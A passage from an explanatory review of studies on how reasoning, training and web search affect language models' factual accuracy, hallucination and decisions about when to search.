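To see what training changed, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question beforehand. Among questions that a model first got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6% to 13% of those with none, so 128 failures do not prove that a fact is missing. After training, one or two attempts often did as well as 16 or 32 had before. The gap between the trained and untrained models was much smaller with 256 attempts, which suggests that training mostly raised the probability of answers the model could already produce.

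The most useful training questions were those the models never answered correctly in the 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full improvement. Some correct answers appeared during the many further attempts in training, and the reward then made those answers more likely. The reward gave no credit for abstaining, so the models may also have learned to guess more often.

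SimpleQA was the exception in both studies. Yang and colleagues point out that a model learns little from rewards if it is almost never right. That can't fully explain why gpt-oss-20b, which earned plenty of rewards on TriviaQA, gained only 0.6 points on SimpleQA (not statistically significant). More likely, these fairly small models never stored most of the answers.

### How one false statement leads to others

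A model generates each token from all the text so far, so an early mistake can make later ones more likely. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B with three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began their replies with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and supported this by claiming that it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. When asked separately about their false supporting claims, GPT-3.5 identified 67% of its own as false, GPT-4 87% and Llama 94%.

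These figures may overstate what the models knew. Every claim the researchers checked was false, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Mixing in true claims would show how much of the result came from a tendency to answer "no".

A model that reasons before answering doesn't have to justify a hasty "yes" or "no". When prompted with "Let's think step by step", GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered all the senator questions correctly, and their error rates fell to about 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. The prompt gave mixed results for Llama.

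Mistakes could still spread within the reasoning. In one flight question, GPT-3.5 went wrong as follows:

1. The prompt listed two flights from city E, to cities N and B.
2. GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three options from E.
3. It named N and B, then added a flight to city C that did not exist.
4. It chose the flight to C as the only one that might lead to the destination, city M.

The prompt contained all the flights, and GPT-3.5 could identify in a separate conversation that the one from E to C was not among them. GPT-3.5 had first given the wrong count, then invented the flight, which made the list match that count. When Zhang and colleagues combined three problems into each question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered more than half of these questions incorrectly despite reasoning step by step.

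Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They gave 2,500 problems to a reasoning and a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. A larger model located the error in each failed solution and, if the error was factual, rewrote that step as a separate question. Qwen3-4B answered this question correctly in nearly 70% of the failures. When a different judge checked the same responses from the non-reasoning version, the share was 59%.

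Hu and colleagues attribute the result to interference from the surrounding reasoning, but chance could explain part of it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time in any context. It will sometimes fail during its reasoning and succeed when asked the question separately, even though the context had no effect. Asking each question separately many times would show how often this happens.

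A second experiment supports their explanation more directly. When they added irrelevant conditions to mathematics problems without changing the answers, the reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.8% to 81.5%. They also trained the non-reasoning version to favour steps that agreed with its other attempts at the same problem. Errors on facts it knew fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all problems, while errors from missing knowledge hardly changed.

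Gekhman and colleagues provide the evidence closest to closed-book questions. They used a model with web search to check every fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

| Facts in the reasoning | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared chains of thought for the same question, using only questions with at least ten chains that contained a false fact and ten that didn't. They plotted accuracy with a false fact against accuracy without one and fitted a line. A slope of 1, with the line passing through zero, would mean no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which suggests a much smaller effect than the table does. Question difficulty therefore probably accounts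 for much of the gap in the table.

Even these slopes may exaggerate the effect. Some accuracies are imprecise because they are based on as few as ten chains, and random error in the horizontal-axis values flattens a fitted line. The checker was also told to mark facts as false if it found no evidence for them, so it may have rejected some that were true but obscure.

A model can recall a false fact and still reach the right answer. For example, a model that wrongly recalls that France hosted the first AI Safety Summit can still answer that the summit was not in Africa.

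*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) reports a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in the reasoning and in the answer for models that describe images. As in the closed-book comparison, the correlation does not prove that one caused the other, since an unclear image could cause hallucinations in both.

Gekhman and colleagues estimated that keeping only chains of thought that recall facts and get them all right would raise single-answer accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But a system that can search the web to check these facts could also look up the answer. The finding may be more useful in training, where developers could reward models for recalling correct facts as they reason.

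### Why the remaining errors are harder to detect

Reasoning can also make a wrong answer look more certain. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods of detecting hallucinations, with and without CoT. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

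Detection of mistakes became worse with CoT in 440 of 768 comparisons (57%). This is a modest majority, and the comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same models and questions. Accuracy mostly improved with CoT, which could explain part of the decline in detection. If CoT corrects a model's least confident mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to detect.

On the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge, CoT raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%, but made its answer probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.77). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave its wrong answers low probabilities without CoT but high probabilities with it.

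One trivia question asked for the actor Walter Matthau's first film. A model using a form of CoT that works through simpler questions first gave the wrong film, but wrote that its answer was based on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. When the researchers sampled more answers, the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 answers with one detection method and 1 of 20 with another. Disagreement among the answers still showed the model's uncertainty.

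Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on such disagreement are more robust under CoT, but their results are mixed. Across four of the datasets, the two main disagreement methods became worse with CoT in 48 and 56 of 96 comparisons, while asking the model to check its own answer against other samples became worse in 68. On TriviaQA, however, one of the disagreement methods became worse in 21 of 24 comparisons, more often than any other method with published counts. The counts don't show the size of each decline. Anyone who uses a confidence measure to decide when a model should abstain would therefore need to test it on answers that include reasoning.

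### Why turning reasoning on helps more than extending it

Zhao and colleagues also found large gains when they compared reasoning with little or no reasoning. Their finding that longer reasoning rarely improves factual accuracy comes from their main experiments, which compared shorter reasoning with longer reasoning.

GPT-5 on SimpleQA shows both effects. Zhao and colleagues report an F-score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong answers more than abstentions:

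F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Here c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number of abstentions. GPT-5's results give an F-score of 28% with almost no reasoning and 53% with low reasoning effort, which uses about 480 tokens per question. The score stayed at around 52% even when the reasoning became ten times as long.

A moderate amount of reasoning is often enough for a model to recall a fact it has stored. Further reasoning recovers little more, and it can't supply facts the model hasn't stored. The experiment with filler text fits this pattern, since the benefit of extra computation stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens.

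Reasoning can help more when a question requires more steps. On FRAMES, where questions often combine several facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% without reasoning to 64.9% with low reasoning effort. Part of this gain came from answering more often, because GPT-5 had declined 75% of the questions when it didn't reason. But its accuracy on the questions it answered also rose, from 58% to 81%. Qwen3-8B gained 8.7 points on FRAMES with reasoning, although reasoning had not improved its accuracy on SimpleQA.

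The choice of measure explains some of the remaining disagreement. Gekhman and colleagues found large gains for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified when they gave it up to 100 attempts, while Zhao and colleagues found none for the smaller Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA with one answer per question. A correct answer that appears once in 100 attempts raises pass@100 but has almost no effect on single-answer accuracy. The larger model probably also stores more facts.

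The difference between stored and missing facts would also explain why PaLM gained much more from CoT on older facts in FreshQA than on newer ones. Reasoning helps mostly with facts the model has stored, so the measured benefit depends on which facts are tested.

### What remains unexplained

Nobody has shown what a model computes while it processes filler text, or why too much filler makes recall worse. Gekhman and colleagues measured how filler affects answers but did not trace the effect inside the model. It is also unclear why gpt-oss-20b recalled more facts after training even though its written reasoning looked no better.

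The advantage from turning reasoning on often widened as the number of attempts grew to 100, while the advantage from Yang and colleagues' training had narrowed by 256 attempts. Reasoning may recover facts that repeated direct answers would miss, but the two studies used different models and questions. Applying both methods to the same model would show whether they recover the same facts.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning models hallucinate more in general. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that they do, but also a dispute over whether this is true of models that have completed every stage of post-training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources on related questions in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no comparison under matched conditions establishing that a particular change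 both improves reasoning and makes a model less reliable on facts.

To test whether false intermediate facts cause false answers, researchers could replace one true fact in a chain of thought with a false one and have the model continue. They could also repeat the filler experiment with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. Filler should not help with arbitrary facts the model never learned, so if accuracy still rose, some of the gain on older facts might also come from better guessing.

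## Questions that mix known and unknown facts

A model can fail a compositional question because it lacks one fact, even if it knows the rest. If a question needs three unrelated facts and the model has a 90% chance of knowing each, it has a 73% chance (0.9³) of knowing all three. If one of the facts is an event after the model's training cutoff, that chance falls to almost zero, and the model has to guess or infer the answer.

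Reasoning can still help the model split such a question into parts, answer the parts it has the facts for and identify what it would need to look up. This can guide the search if the model has a search tool. Without one, the final answer is often still no better than a guess, which fits the flat CoT scores on CuQA.

### A question with one unknown part

One question in FreshQA is how many years the world's population took to grow from 7 billion to 8 billion. Wang and colleagues use it to show how a question can combine known and unknown parts. The table marks each part as known or unknown for GPT-3.5, whose training data end in September 2021.

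| Part of the question | Status | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did the population reach 7 billion? | Known | 31 October 2011 |
| When did it reach 8 billion? | Unknown | 15 November 2022 |
| How many years separate the two dates? | Needs only subtraction | 11 |

With CoT alone, GPT-3.5 could recall the first date and identify the second as missing. If it had learned that the population was growing by about 80 million people a year, it could also estimate the answer by dividing 1,000 million by 80 million to get 12.5 years, which is close but wrong. If a search supplies the second date, the model only has to subtract.

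Which parts of a question are unknown depends on the model. Both dates fall before GPT-4o-mini's October 2023 cutoff, so that model may not need to search.

### How Self-DC decides when to search

Wang and colleagues designed Self-DC, short for Self Divide-and-Conquer, to search only for what a model does not know. It works as follows:

1. The model gets a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the question. In one version, the model states its confidence as a percentage. In the other, the score is the average probability of the tokens in a short answer.
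2. If the score is α − β or lower, a program searches the web and the model answers from the results.
3. If the score is α + β or higher, the model writes a background passage from memory and answers from that.
4. If the score is in between, the model splits the question into sub-questions, and the program repeats the procedure for each one.
5. The model combines the answers to the sub-questions into a final answer.

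Here α is the middle of the uncertain range and β is half its width. To prevent endless splitting, the program searches when the model produces only one sub-question or splitting reaches a set depth, which was three levels in the main tests.

Wang and colleagues chose the values of α and β for CuQA using 50 questions that they kept out of the test. For GPT-4o-mini they set α to 0.6 and β to 0.1, so the program searched when the score was 0.5 or lower and relied on memory when it was 0.7 or higher. If a model with these settings gave the population question a score of 0.6, between these two thresholds, it would split the question. If it then gave the first date 0.9 and the second 0.2, it would recall the first, search for the second and subtract one from the other.

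### What search added on CuQA

The table compares methods by judged accuracy, in percent. The second column gives the number of searches for GPT-4o-mini on the 500 CuQA questions.

| Method | Searches | CuQA, GPT-4o-mini | CuQA, GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | FreshQA, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT without search | 0 | 46.0 | 36.6 | 53.8 |
| Plain retrieval | 500 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 63.4 |
| Self-DC, stated confidence | 78 | 53.8 | 49.4 | 59.8 |
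| Self-DC, token probability | 468 | 56.4 | 50.6 | 66.4 |
| Self-Ask | up to 500 | 48.4 | 11.2 | 59.0 |
| IRCoT | 1,500 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 61.4 |

Plain retrieval searches once, using the whole question as the query. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on CuQA by 9.4 points over CoT. Wang and colleagues think the gain was limited because searching for a whole compositional question returns many irrelevant documents.

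Self-DC with token probabilities beat plain retrieval by one point, or five questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also saved only 32 searches. The likely reason is that about 90% of the confidence scores were below 0.5, so the program searched right away for nearly every question.

The version with stated confidence used searches far more efficiently. It scored 7.4 points above direct answering, a net gain of 37 questions, with only 78 searches. The two models rarely gave fine-grained confidence scores such as 0.82 or 0.61. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 gave a score of zero on more than 65% of questions and above 0.9 on about 20%.

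Splitting questions was the weakest part of the method. Accuracy fell steadily as Wang and colleagues widened the uncertain range. Of the errors they examined, 40% came from repetitive sub-questions and 13% from irrelevant or incorrect ones, such as "What month is it now?". In another 13%, the model split the question correctly but answered it wrongly. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.8% on easy CuQA questions and 33.3% on hard ones, which merge several easier questions. Judging by the overall score, however, the test included only about 50 hard questions.

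### Searching between reasoning steps

IRCoT, the most accurate method on CuQA with GPT-4o-mini, alternates between reasoning and searching. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, illustrate it with the question of which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in:

1. A first search uses the question as the query. It finds a page about the roller coaster that does not mention the country.
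2. The model writes one sentence of reasoning, that a company called Mack Rides made Lost Gravity.
3. This sentence becomes the next query, which finds a page about the company and its country.
4. The two steps alternate until the model writes an answer or reaches a limit.
5. The model then answers the question from all the paragraphs collected.

A search using the original question could not have found the second page directly because the question does not name the company. Reasoning helps here by producing a better query, and each search supplies facts for the next sentence.

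More searches also bring in more documents, which could explain part of IRCoT's lead on CuQA. Trivedi and colleagues had controlled for this by limiting every method to 15 paragraphs. Across four datasets, IRCoT with GPT-3 still found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search did. It also raised F1 by 7 to 13 points on three of them. On the fourth, GPT-3 did about as well without any documents, so it may already have known the relevant facts.

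IRCoT beat plain retrieval on CuQA by 9.2 points with GPT-4o-mini but by only 2.2 with GPT-3.5-turbo-1106. On FreshQA, where most questions need one step, it scored two points below plain retrieval with GPT-4o-mini. Searching between steps therefore seems most useful when a question needs several steps and the model can write useful queries.

Self-Ask also alternates between a model and a search engine, but the model has to write explicit follow-up questions for the search engine to answer. All three demonstrations in the prompt stated that follow-up questions were needed, but on CuQA the models tended to skip them and answer immediately, so they rarely searched.

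A lack of searching can explain why Self-Ask barely helped GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.4% with it and 46.4% with direct answering. But GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 scored far lower with Self-Ask (11.2%) than with direct answering (34.2%), and a lack of searching can't explain that drop. This model also scored only 9.6% with the few-shot CoT prompt, which used the same three questions as the Self-Ask prompt, so something about these demonstrations probably lowered both scores.

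### When a model knows every part

A model can also fail to combine facts it knows. In 2022, Press and colleagues found this failure in the GPT-3 models and introduced the term "compositionality gap" for how often it happens. The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it answers correctly. If a model answers all the sub-questions for 100 questions correctly but gets only 60 of those questions right, its gap is 40%.

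The gap has narrowed in newer models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested models on four tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. It was also smaller in reasoning models, at 18% in o4-mini compared with 49% in GPT-4o, and 31% in DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% in DeepSeek-V3. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

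Writing out an intermediate answer, such as the author's name, may help because the model can then process it again from the first layer. According to research reviewed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a model's lower layers find the intermediate answer and its upper layers use it to find the final one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the upper layers often fail to use a correct intermediate answer.

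*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) found that the best models combined facts without written reasoning in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

By 2026, the strongest models could combine two or three facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% correctly when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 as filler, and 46% and 18% without them.

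Subramani (2026) estimates in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that GPT-6 Astra can manage four or five reasoning steps, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One question asks the model to identify the inventor for whom Belgrade's airport is named, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right, and Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. This was an informal test of 24 prompts, but the difference between the models was large.

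Written reasoning adds less than it used to when a strong model has to combine a few well-known facts. It may help more with recently learned facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts until they could recall each one perfectly. Without written reasoning, the models still did no better than chance at combining two of them.

Some failures on CuQA could come from the compositionality gap rather than missing facts. Wang and colleagues did not report how often each model could answer the sub-questions separately, a figure that would show how many failures had each cause.

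### Reasoning with unfamiliar facts

Search can help only if a model can reason about facts it has just read. *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (Zhang, 2024) tested an older GPT-3.5 model with CoT on 100 two-step questions from HotpotQA. Its accuracy was 40% without documents and 83% when the prompt contained exactly the facts it needed. Accuracy fell to 74% when irrelevant facts made up half of the text and 73% when they made up four-fifths.

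The model had more trouble with facts that contradicted what it had learned. Zhang changed the supporting facts for a set of science questions so that a wrong option became correct. Accuracy fell from 97% to 75%, and the model gave the original answer to 20% of the questions, which accounts for most of its errors.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models reason less well about unfamiliar subjects. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing the names, numbers and dates, using rules to keep each version consistent. For example, if an article reported fourteen casualties (nine injured and five dead), the replacement numbers also had to add up.

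The table shows overall accuracy for three of the nine models.

| Model | Real articles | Fictitious articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.7% | 90.3% | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | −1.4 |

The stronger models, at least, kept most of their reasoning ability on unfamiliar facts. The relative loss was still considerable, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the article, the nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points.

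Weaker reasoning may not explain all of this loss. Accuracy also fell by 2 to 9 points on questions that only required finding an answer stated in the text, so unfamiliar names may have been harder for the models to read or track. Memory could also have raised the scores on real articles, but the models gave a remembered answer instead of the fictitious one in only 1% to 3% of their failures on reasoning questions.

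The models were less accurate when a text mixed real and fictitious facts than when all the facts were fictitious. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Tighidet and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the text and what the models learned in training about the remaining familiar subjects. News often creates the same conflict, for example when a well-known company appoints a new chief executive.

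Reasoning improved accuracy on fictitious articles but did not close the gap with real ones. On reasoning questions, OLMo-3-7B-Think, which has CoT training, outscored the version without it by 12.6 points on fictitious articles and 15.0 points on real ones. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium improved its accuracy on fictitious articles from 87.7% to 89.9%, but at high effort accuracy fell to 88.3%.

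### How well newer models decide when to search

A model that reasons well about documents must still decide correctly when to search for them. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025. They believed these dates fell after the models' cutoffs. Each model could choose whether to use its company's search tool. The table shows how often three of the models searched.

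| Model | Well-known facts | Recent news | News questions with a time cue | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast both answered 83% of the news questions correctly with search, compared with 37% and 24% without it. Mistral Small was right 38 of the 39 times it searched. It did not search on 152 questions, and on 90 of those it replied that it lacked enough information, although a search might have found it.

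The models searched less when a question had no time cue (a year or a word such as "recent" or "latest"), so part of their apparent self-knowledge was a response to the wording. Some decisions not to search may still have been reasonable. When the models had no search tool and chose to answer a news question, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

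The prompts also differed. Most of the models were instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know, but GPT-5 mini was not. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku but could not reliably measure when those models searched.

Their questions were about either well-known facts or news, so the results do not show whether a model would search for only the missing part of a mixed question. CuQA's question about whether the first AI Safety Summit took place in Africa would be a difficult case because it contains no time cue and a model can easily guess the answer.

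Searching may not help a model even when it lacks a fact, so *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes need from utility. A model needs help if its answer without the tool falls below a set standard. The utility of a search is the model's score with the search minus its score without it, and this difference can be negative.

In one study, researchers asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chats, and scored the factual accuracy of each description. Searching improved 44% of gpt-oss-120b's answers that needed help but worsened 32% of those that were already good. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it chose whether to search. Choosing the better of the answers with and without search for each question in hindsight would have scored 0.94.

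The hindsight score exaggerates what better decisions could achieve. Suppose searching has no effect and every answer scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average score is 0.85, but the better of two answers averages 0.875. Asking each question several times with and without search would show how much of GPT-5.5's gap comes from this random variation.

Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict need from the models' internal activations. For most of the open-weight models, this worked better than asking the model whether it needed help. When the classifier determined whether to search, gpt-oss-120b searched on 72% of questions and scored 0.76, the same as when it always searched. Predicting utility was harder because utility also depends on what the search returns.

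Search can also discourage a model from abstaining. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on answerable and unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question was "What is the capital of Georgia?", where "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstentions on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. More reasoning did not improve the balance between answering and abstaining for o4-mini. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its cost per correct response, while its overall accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.0%.
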